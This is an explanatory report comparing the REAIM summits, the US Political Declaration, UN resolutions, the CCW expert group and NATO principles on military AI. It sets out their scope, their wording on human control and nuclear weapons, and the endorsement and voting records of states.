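# How the REAIM process relates to the US Political Declaration, UN resolutions and NATO principles on military AI

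## The tracks, their sponsors and their rules

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, logistics, intelligence, training and command. Since 2023 governments have tried in several forums at once to agree on how they should use it. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The United States wrote a Political Declaration and invited other states to endorse it. The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on the subject in 2024 and two more in 2025. A group of government experts in Geneva works only on autonomous weapons, and NATO has had its own principles since 2021. These tracks differ in who sponsors them, who may take part and how they reach decisions, and none has yet produced a new legally binding rule for states.

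### Autonomous weapons and the rest of military AI

The older debate concerns autonomous weapons, which UN texts call lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes them as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have debated them for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only systems that perform all three functions. Most other states reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate test for identification would narrow the talks too far. The definition matters because it determines which weapons a future agreement would exclude.

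Military AI is a much larger category. The outcome document of the second summit, REAIM (2024), lists command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics. The US Declaration also covers administrative work. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), includes payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion among the "military AI capabilities" that the Declaration covers. Both are US defence officials, and one helped to develop the Declaration.

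Decision support systems, some of which suggest targets, fall between autonomous weapons and administrative software such as payroll systems. For example, a program might sift surveillance data and propose buildings to strike, with an officer approving each one. Because a human makes the selection, the program is not an autonomous weapon as the term is usually described, even though its proposals may largely determine what gets hit. Talks that deal only with autonomous weapons can therefore miss such programs.

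That gap is the reason for two series of UN resolutions. When the General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one member states sent in submissions, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer from this that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, which seems right because they have been discussing those weapons for much longer.

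### The REAIM summits

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), and government representatives agreed on a Call to Action. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, which ended with a Blueprint for Action. The third, originally planned for September 2025, took place in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026 and produced the Pathways to Action. Kenya has announced a fourth for Nairobi in April 2027.

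REAIM has no fixed membership; the host invites participants. Spain invited 160 countries to A Coruña, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS*. More than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations attended, the ministry reported in *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). Just Security's July 2026 survey of the tracks, *AI in the Military Domain*, explains that the organisers have consistently excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

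Companies and researchers take part in the discussions, but states sign the outcome documents. The Pathways to Action therefore describes REAIM as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative". Each government decides whether to sign, without a vote, and the document stands whatever the others do. Signing creates no legal duty. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

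Each host government runs its own summit. Spain's foreign and defence ministries ran the one in A Coruña, and the Netherlands and South Korea helped carry over the work of the earlier summits.

### GC REAIM and the role of HCSS

At the first summit, the Dutch foreign ministry launched an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), to write a report with recommendations for governments, armed forces and industry. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, served as the commission's secretariat at the ministry's request.

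HCSS organised the commission's work and supported the research and drafting. Although the commission shares the REAIM name, HCSS does not run the REAIM summits or negotiate the documents that states sign there. Three of its staff made up the secretariat: Michel Rademaker as its head, Sofia Romansky as project coordinator and "penholder" (the person who keeps the draft), and Tim Sweijs as scientific adviser. Sweijs and Romansky also publish on the subject under their own names. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), they counted at least seven international initiatives devoted to governing military AI. They know the field well, but they are not detached observers because they worked for the commission.

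Byung-se Yun, South Korea's foreign minister from 2013 to 2017, chaired the commission. GC REAIM's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), names 17 other commissioners and an Expert Advisory Group of 31. The commissioners include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a brigadier general from Singapore's defence ministry and a member of Ghana's Data Protection Commission.

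HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* sorts the members by region, from North America to Oceania. The members are geographically diverse, but the labels slightly overstate this. Denise Garcia appears under Latin America and Thompson Chengeta under Africa, although the same page lists her at a US university and him at a British law school. Five of the 17 commissioners work at American universities, and none has a listed Russian affiliation.

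The expert group drew on the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and SIPRI, which also study these negotiations. Vincent Boulanin, who co-wrote the SIPRI chapter, was a member of the group. The experts gave advice and wrote policy notes, but only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the report.

GC REAIM met in Washington, Seoul, South Africa, Abu Dhabi and The Hague between July 2024 and June 2025. The Washington and Hague meetings coincided with NATO summits, and the Seoul meeting with the second REAIM summit. Before publication, the commission took written comments on the draft from outside, including from the foreign and defence ministries of the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. It presents the result as the independent judgement of its members. Taking outside comments is compatible with that, but the governments closest to REAIM did see the draft.

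The report came out on 24 September 2025, and the commission HCSS had served then ended its work. Five commissioners still presented the report in plenary at the A Coruña summit. HCSS held a workshop the day before the summit (HCSS 2026), and the commission organised a closed roundtable with officials from several states. The commissioners and HCSS had the access of invited advisers, but the delegations decided what to sign.

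### The Political Declaration

The US State Department announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit on 16 February 2023. The Declaration is a separate document from the Call to Action, which dates from the same summit. Vestner and François-Blouin's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes the Call to Action as a joint text of the states present and the Declaration as a text the United States presented in addition.

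The United States revised the Declaration and opened it for endorsement that November. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsements on 1 November. *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, dates the final text to 9 November.

A state joins the Political Declaration by endorsing the whole text. It then agrees to carry out ten measures in its armed forces, make its commitment public and keep talking with the other endorsing states. Only endorsing states may refine the measures or add to them. The Declaration does not change a state's existing legal obligations or create new ones, as Steene and Jenks stress.

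The US Political Declaration is non-binding, but it led to a fair amount of formal follow-up. The State Department hosted a first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's notice, records plans for three working groups led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. This follow-up depended on the United States, however, which had suspended its work on the Declaration by July 2026, according to Just Security.

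### The two series of General Assembly resolutions

Austria leads the autonomous weapons resolutions, which the Assembly adopted each December from 2023 to 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsor the military AI resolutions, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024 and December 2025. A state can support both series, as Austria did in 2025 when it co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean text.

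Both series of resolutions follow the same route. Sponsors bring a draft to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The committee votes in the autumn and the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. Every UN member has one vote in each. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for certain important questions, while Just Security treats a simple majority as the threshold for these resolutions. Both 2025 resolutions passed with far more than two-thirds.

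A General Assembly resolution of this kind makes recommendations to states but cannot compel them. It can assign work to UN staff and, unlike a summit communiqué, schedule UN meetings. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, the first meeting on such weapons that the Assembly had mandated at UN headquarters. Its 2025 resolution on military AI led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all member and observer states, industry, researchers and civil society.

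### The expert group in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts specific types of weapons through separate protocols. In 2016 its parties, now 128, set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which has led the treaty's work on the subject since 2017. The group's members are state delegations rather than individual experts. Other states and non-governmental organisations may attend, but only the parties make decisions, which they do by consensus.

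From 2024 to 2026 the group's mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase "without prejudging its nature" is a compromise between parties that want a new protocol, which would be a treaty in its own right, and others that would accept at most a political agreement or think that existing law is enough. In November 2026 the parties agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, the AFP news agency reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

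The group's reports are not binding, but it is the only track already attached to a treaty, so only it has a ready procedure for turning its work into law for the states that ratify it. The group's chair in these years was a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, which gave the Netherlands a prominent role here as well as in REAIM and the military AI resolutions.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

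NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy, before any REAIM document or the US Declaration existed. The principles apply to all NATO members, now 32, and to any state that joins. NATO decides by consensus among governments that already plan and train together. The principles are political commitments without treaty force, but an alliance can build them into joint projects and common standards in a way that a summit cannot.

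Steene and Jenks note that the Declaration's paragraph on unintended bias is "very similar" to NATO's principle on the subject, and trace it to a US Defense Department principle.

### Consensus, majorities and endorsements

Under consensus, any participating state can block a text by objecting. The UN Disarmament Commission, a separate deliberative body, works this way. In 2026 the United States opposed an agenda item there on emerging technologies that many states wanted, and the commission could meet only informally. Diplomats often blame the consensus rule for the slow pace of arms control. The rule also protects states with strong armed forces, and Just Security says this is why many of them want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW and out of the General Assembly.

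The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it can act over the objections of the United States and Russia, as it did on both resolutions in December 2025. But it cannot make the outvoted states take part in what follows. A consensus text on autonomous weapons, if the CCW parties ever agreed on one, would at least have the acceptance of those that build such weapons.

Endorsement avoids both problems because it requires less of states. No state can block the text, and none loses a vote. But a roll-call vote in the General Assembly shows who was for, who was against and who abstained, whereas a list of endorsements shows only who was for. A missing name may mean opposition, indifference or unfinished paperwork. The list can also grow after the summit, and HCSS put the number of signatories of the Pathways to Action at more than 40 later in February 2026. Each REAIM summit produces a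 new document, so a government that signed one has to decide again whether to sign the next.

| Track | Sponsor and start | Scope | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | Netherlands and South Korea, 2023 | All military AI | States the host invites (not Russia), with industry, researchers and civil society | Each state chooses whether to endorse | None |
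| Political Declaration | United States, 2023; work suspended by July 2026 | All military AI and autonomy | Endorsing states | Each state chooses whether to endorse | None |
| Autonomous weapons resolutions | Austria, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | All UN members | Majority vote | Recommendations to states; can mandate UN meetings and reports |
| Military AI resolutions | Netherlands and South Korea, 2024 | Military AI other than autonomous weapons | All UN members | Majority vote | Recommendations to states; can mandate UN meetings and reports |
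| Group of Governmental Experts | CCW parties, 2016 | Autonomous weapons | 128 parties; others may attend | Consensus | None in itself; could lead to a binding protocol |
| NATO principles | NATO allies, 2021 | Allies' military AI | 32 allies | Consensus | Political commitment |

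## What the texts require and where they differ

The documents on military AI use much of the same language, and nearly all of them affirm international law, hold people responsible for what AI systems do and favour careful testing. They differ in how strongly they commit governments politically, which bodies of law they name and how much human control over force they call for. They differ most on nuclear weapons, where a commitment to human control has twice been included and later dropped.

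These documents have no legal force, so the verbs they use matter. The Political Declaration of November 2023 says that states "should" take ten measures and that those endorsing it "will" implement them. The REAIM documents of 2024 and 2026 instead "invite" governments, companies, universities and civil society to act, so even the Pathways to Action's line about upholding international law is formally an invitation. Resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), mostly "encourages" states, and its firmest instructions are to the Secretary-General. As worded, the Political Declaration is the most demanding of these texts, though only for the states that endorse it.

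### Scope and international law

REAIM's Blueprint for Action is about as broad as the Political Declaration but gives particular attention to five uses: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Pathways to Action also mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) as an advance that might outpace the methods for checking such systems.

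Resolution 79/239 covers military AI from "pre-design" to decommissioning, including its sale. It overlaps with the autonomous weapons resolutions more than the division into two series suggests, because its statement that international law applies also covers AI in weapons. The "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" applied only to the report it requested from the Secretary-General. Resolution 80/57, the 2025 text in the Austrian-led series, covers only autonomous weapons.

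All the texts affirm international law, but they differ in which bodies of law they name. The opening paragraph of the Declaration version published by the U.S. Department of State in February 2023 mentions only international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight in armed conflict. The November version adds that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, but still does not mention human rights law. The Blueprint and resolution 79/239 name humanitarian law, human rights law and the UN Charter, which governs when a state may use force at all. The Pathways to Action names humanitarian and human rights law but not the Charter. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that the 2023 Call to Action stresses national law and relevant regional and international frameworks.

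These omissions do not remove anyone's legal duties, but they do affect what governments have agreed to discuss. For example, humanitarian law mostly does not apply to soldiers who use AI to watch a border in peacetime, so the Declaration provides less guidance on their conduct than the UN resolution does.

### Human control, judgement and responsibility

| Text | Words on the human role | What the words apply to |
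|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | "a responsible human chain of command and control"; "appropriate context-informed judgments" | Military AI in general; the people who use it or approve its use |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Measures to keep humans appropriately involved |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | "human judgment and control over the use of force" | National safeguards, mentioned in the preamble |
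| Pathways to Action, 2026 | "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" | Decision support systems |

The Blueprint and the resolution match almost word for word, which is unsurprising because the Netherlands and South Korea were behind both. In each, the reference to human control follows the words "measures that relate to". A government could adopt such a measure and still field a weapon that people have very little control over.

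REAIM's Pathways to Action does not mention "human control" or "the use of force". It makes the right degree of human involvement depend on the operation, the system's function and technical limits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Anyone who wants a general rule on human control will see this as a step back from 2024. The reference to fatigue is still useful, because tired officers are worse at checking a machine.

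The Political Declaration has no clause on human control over force. It relies on senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications", on trained users and on the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The Blueprint states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and the Pathways to Action assigns it to "States and individuals" for omissions as well as actions. This strong wording does not make up for weak wording on control, because a commander can be answerable for an attack that nobody controlled at the moment it happened.

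### Testing, legal review and accountability

Under the Declaration, states should give each system an explicit use and test it rigorously for that use throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its safety features have not degraded. The Pathways to Action also links each system to the "defined use cases" for which it has passed tests, and adds certification where appropriate and testing requirements in procurement. The Blueprint mostly commits governments to discuss such measures further, and resolution 79/239 sets no testing standard.

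A legal review checks whether a state could lawfully use a new weapon. The Declaration gives legal reviews as one example of the "appropriate steps" a state might take for any military AI. The Pathways to Action is firmer because it makes them a separate recommendation, but only for "weapons, means, and methods of warfare". A government could argue that analytical software is none of the three.

The Pathways to Action is the most practical text on accountability. It recommends audit trails, incident reporting and clear chains of command, and suggests that states consider digital forensics and reviews after operations. The Declaration also requires documentation that defence staff can audit, but Steene and Jenks point out that this does not extend to people outside a state's defence establishment. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about implementation, and the Pathways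 to Action encourages sharing where national security allows, but neither document gives an outside body the right to inspect anything.

### Bias clauses and their American ancestry

The clauses on bias are the best evidence of where some of this language came from. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. It promised "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" under the equity principle. NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO promised "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias, and states should likewise take "proactive steps" under the Declaration. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's clause to the Defense Department, but "proactive" is NATO's word,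 so the drafters probably drew on both.

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, supports this account, describing NATO's principles as "substantially similar" to the American ones and the Declaration as a way to internationalise both. The Declaration's clause on senior oversight also resembles a Pentagon directive that already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Much of what other endorsers took on was therefore already American policy.

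The word "unintended" is deliberate. Steene and Jenks explain that an army might want its promotion software to favour air-defence specialists, and that the clause leaves it free to build in that preference. Resolution 79/239 is more specific about possible harm, naming gender, race and age, but only in its preamble. The Pathways to Action treats bias as a problem for AI assurance, the work of checking that a system is reliable and secure.

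The evidence for American origins is weaker for the REAIM documents than for the Declaration, because one of the people who worked on the Declaration has described its origins. Su and colleagues found the same themes, including accountability, reliability and human control, across a group of initiatives that included a 2021 Chinese position paper. The common wording shows that China and NATO members share some ideas, but not who influenced whom.

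Similar wording also does not show whether armed forces comply. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which a state publicly supports a norm for the sake of its reputation or to gain access to discussions, but changes nothing at home. Military secrecy makes this hard to detect. They also report the criticism that neither the Call to Action nor the Declaration defines "responsible AI". Without a definition, it is difficult to say what compliance would look like.

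### Two examples: a targeting tool and an autonomous drone

Suppose an army uses a program that ranks possible targets, and an officer approves each strike. Like other decision support systems, this program normally falls outside the autonomous weapons resolutions and the Geneva talks, but the broader texts cover it. Under the Declaration, the state should define the program's purpose, test it, keep auditable records and train the officer to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation uncritically. The Blueprint lists decision support in combat among the uses that deserve special attention, and says users should be able to understand and trace the program's output. Under the Pathways to Action, the program should support the officer's judgement without replacing it, and the state should assess its risks before use.

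None of these documents sets a minimum time for an officer to consider each target or a maximum number of targets per hour. A state whose officers approve a strike every few seconds might be ignoring the purpose of the training clause without breaking any numerical limit.

Every track also covers a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself, though the NATO principles apply only if the army belongs to an ally. The Declaration's measures on testing and training apply again. Under the Declaration, senior officials should also oversee the drone's development and deployment, and the state should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate it. Under the Pathways to Action, the drone should go through a legal review, and the degree of human involvement should suit the context. The sentence about not replacing human judgement does not apply, because it concerns decision support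 systems and this drone has no officer to support. The Blueprint comes closest to setting a limit with its phrase on "human judgement and control over the use of force", but that phrase does not require a person to approve each attack.

The drone thus falls under more tracks than the ranking program, but neither the REAIM documents nor the Declaration forbids it. A prohibition would have to come from the talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, those talks produced an agreement that did not settle whether future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

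### The nuclear clause

The promise of human control over nuclear weapons began outside all these processes. In a paper submitted in 2022 to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

| Date | Document | Human control over nuclear weapons |
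|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US, British and French paper | Included |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | Included |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, final version | Removed |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Included |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 | Absent |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Absent |

According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, the first version of the Declaration kept the key words of the three powers' undertaking but made it a recommendation for all states. Su and colleagues write that the United States removed this recommendation because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The Blueprint then restored the 2022 wording and added that the clause did not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.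 France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Blueprint.

It is less clear why the Pathways to Action has no such clause. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore argue in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Harjani and Liu point to UN resolution 80/23 of 2025, on AI and nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state either opposed or declined to support. This reluctance would explain resistance to a binding rule, but not why a non-binding sentence that four nuclear-armed states had accepted in Seoul was missing less than a year and a half later.

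In the 2025 resolution, the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, pending the weapons' total elimination. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, although they had written the 2022 promise, according to the United Nations' record of the vote. A nuclear power can more easily accept a voluntary promise about "sovereign decisions" than a demand from the Assembly that covers whole systems.

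SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement on keeping human control over nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of the actions this covers. If early-warning software mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack and a president then ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision on the basis of a machine's error. The word "informing" could therefore be important, because a rule about actions "critical to informing" the decision might cover that software, whereas a rule about the final order would not. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used the narrower idea in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* calls such commitments meaningful first steps, but notes that a growing body of expert work has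 identified risks they do not fully address.

### Provisions for follow-up

The Declaration commits its endorsers to continue talks among themselves. The Blueprint contains a general commitment to global and regional dialogue. The Pathways to Action suggests that governments appoint a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, hold joint exercises, visit one another's facilities and consider crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation. All of this is voluntary and has no deadline.

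The UN texts contain fewer suggestions for armed forces but have led to more definite follow-up. Resolution 79/239 required a report from the Secretary-General and put military AI on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. Resolution 80/58 led to the Geneva exchange of June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The South Korean government's notice *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) lists a "structured dialogue" among the subjects of the third resolution in the series.

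### GC REAIM's recommendations and the Pathways to Action

*Responsible by Design*, GC REAIM's September 2025 report, sets out three guiding principles. The development and use of military AI must comply with international law and be guided by widely shared ethical principles. It must follow a structured process of design and testing, with systems engineered so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". The people involved must have the training and institutional support to make informed decisions.

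Five core recommendations put these principles into practice. Harjani and Liu find that the Pathways to Action reflects all three principles but only two of the five recommendations. They cite paragraphs 8 to 10 for the recommendation on ethics and law, and paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 to 21 for the one on national policies.

| GC REAIM's recommendation | Closest provision in the Pathways to Action | Taken up? |
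|---|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Paragraphs 8–10: legal compliance, responsible design, accountability | Yes, in general terms |
| Agree "at a legally binding level" on human control of nuclear decisions | None | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and testing | Paragraphs 12, 15 and 19–21; also 13, 14, 16 and 18 | Yes, in weaker language |
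| Establish a permanent dialogue on military AI | Paragraph 28 addresses future REAIM hosts | No |
| Develop a central expert network | Paragraph 24: regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs, contact directories | In part |

The finding on the principles is right in substance. Paragraph 9 adopts the "responsible by design" approach, paragraph 13 covers training and paragraph 15 covers testing. The document only weakly reflects the commission's engineering requirement, mentioning system and interface design as one way to ensure accountability.

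The paragraphs that Harjani and Liu cite support the two recommendations they count as adopted, but in weaker terms. The commission wanted detailed rules that would "delineate unlawful uses of AI", but the Pathways to Action identifies no such uses. It also wanted national policies that "guarantee" human responsibility, whereas paragraphs 20 and 21 "encourage" clear chains of command and a national focal point. Harjani and Liu could also have cited the paragraphs on training, risk assessment, legal review and audit trails, which all support the second recommendation.

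They are also right that the Pathways to Action omits the commission's nuclear recommendation. The recommendation itself is not entirely consistent. Its heading refers to a legally binding level, but its explanation allows states to act through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", neither of which the Pathways to Action contains. A policy declaration is usually much easier to reverse than a treaty.

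The expert network is the hardest case to judge. Paragraph 24 promotes capacity-building through regional centres and shared directories, which is much of what the commission wanted the network to do, but the commission proposed a single network coordinated by a central hub. Harjani and Liu's two out of five is correct if we count institutions, but a little harsh if we count purposes instead.

Paragraph 4 takes note of the commission's report by name and singles out its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance and oversight, which is more direct evidence of influence than similar wording would be. Taking note of recommendations does not mean accepting them, and the states at A Coruña left out the permanent dialogue the commission had proposed, which would have started as a yearly REAIM meeting and might later have moved into the UN system. Harjani and Liu suggest that governments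 are wary of the cost of new forums. The "structured dialogue" in the UN's 2026 resolution is closer to the commission's proposal than anything in the Pathways to Action.

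## Which states endorsed and how they voted

More than 150 states vote each year for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. The REAIM documents and the Political Declaration each have roughly 60 endorsements or fewer, mostly from states that also vote yes at the UN. The United States once led one of these processes but now opposes or has left most of them. China supports the UN talks on military AI but has endorsed no REAIM document since the first.

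### Endorsements of the three REAIM documents

The 2023 Call to Action had about 60 supporters. Vestner and François-Blouin, writing a month after the summit, counted 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Other accounts give more than 60, and Harjani and Liu at RSIS say "more than 50". Rounding and different counting dates probably explain the differences.

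About 60 of the 96 states at the 2024 Seoul summit endorsed the Blueprint for Action, including the United States but not China.

Thirty-five states had endorsed the Pathways to Action by the summit's closing day, and 40 had by 26 February 2026. The longest list, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), names 45 states but gives no day or month. If all 45 attended the summit, just over half of the 85 countries there have endorsed the document.

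Harjani and Liu concluded that the third document had less support than the first two. The comparison was a little unfair because the third document was three weeks old, while the others had been open for endorsement for well over a year. But even with the ten states that have joined since the closing day, its total is still about 15 short of the Blueprint's, so support did decline.

The list is also heavily European. Thirty-one of the 45 states are in Europe, counting Türkiye, Armenia and Georgia. Four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). The rest are Canada and six states in Asia and the Pacific. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

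### NATO members missing from the Pathways to Action

Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members are on the Spanish list. The missing eight are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States.

The UN record suggests that the alliance is not split over REAIM. Three months before the summit, seven of the eight co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean draft on military AI in the First Committee, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The eighth, the United States, voted against it. The other seven support the founders' wider effort, whatever kept them off the Spanish list.

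### The Political Declaration's list

The Political Declaration had 58 endorsements in late November 2024, up from an initial 32. That was about as many as the Call to Action or the Blueprint had, but China was not among the endorsers. Because the United States has suspended its work on the Declaration, the list is better evidence of past support than of an active group.

### Votes at the United Nations

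The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. Committee and Assembly totals differ because different numbers of states take part in each vote. The 2026 figures cover committee votes only.

| Subject and year | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (78/241) | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 |
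| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (80/57) | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163 in favour | – |
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | 165-2-6 | 159-2-5 |
| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | 163-5-5 | 167-5-5 |
| Military AI, 2026 | 171 in favour | – |
| AI and nuclear weapons, 2025 (80/23) | 115-8-44 | 118-9-44 |

#### Autonomous weapons

Support for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons stayed between 90 and 93 per cent of participating states, including those that abstained, from 2023 to 2025. The first resolution passed in December 2023 with 152 votes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the second passed a year later with 166. Participation rose from 167 states to 184 over that year, and the share in favour fell from 91 to 90 per cent. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the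 UNGA*, an online post, presents the extra votes as an increase in support, but they are explained by the higher turnout. In 2025 fewer states voted yes than in 2024, but the share in favour rose to 93 per cent.

*Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported 164 committee votes in favour that year. The total was 161 in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). It fell to 156 in 2025. In October 2026 it recovered to 163, according to the same campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee's total fell by three between 2023 and 2024, though comparing its 164 in 2023 with the Assembly's 166 in 2024 would suggest growth. Five states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in the Assembly in 2024 after not doing so in committee.

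The group of states voting against has changed more than the majority. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 draft in committee, Computer Weekly reported. In the Assembly in December 2025, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The United States, Poland and Türkiye therefore withheld support, even though all 32 NATO members have accepted the alliance's own principles on military AI.

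#### Military AI

The military AI resolutions began with even less opposition. Only North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 draft in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them in voting no in both the committee and the Assembly. The 171 votes in favour in October 2026 are the most either series has received in committee.

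*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports 166 votes in favour in the 2025 committee vote, but the official record lists 163. The official record is the better source because it names every state.

The opponents did not all object to the same things. States can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, and in 2025 Russia alone voted against the first introductory paragraph, while the United States alone voted against the second. Both opposed operative paragraphs 8, 9 and 10. Paraguay abstained on paragraph 10 despite co-sponsoring the whole text.

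#### AI and nuclear weapons

Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems, had far less support than the other two. It received 118 votes in the Assembly, while the military AI resolution received 167 the same day.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. In all, 44 states abstained, so hesitation extended well beyond the nuclear-armed states.

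### Eight states across the tracks

| State | REAIM documents | Political Declaration | Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | Autonomous weapons, 2025 (Assembly) | Military AI, 2025 (committee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed the first two, not the third | Wrote it | For | Against | Against |
| China | Endorsed the first only | Not endorsed | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| Russia | None; organisers excluded it | Not endorsed | Against | Against | Against |
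| India | Has not endorsed the third | Not endorsed | Against | For | For |
| Israel | Has not endorsed the third | Not confirmed | Abstained | Against | Against |
| South Korea | All three | Endorsed | For | For | For |
| Netherlands | All three | Endorsed | For | For | For |
| Britain | All three | Endorsed | For | For | For |

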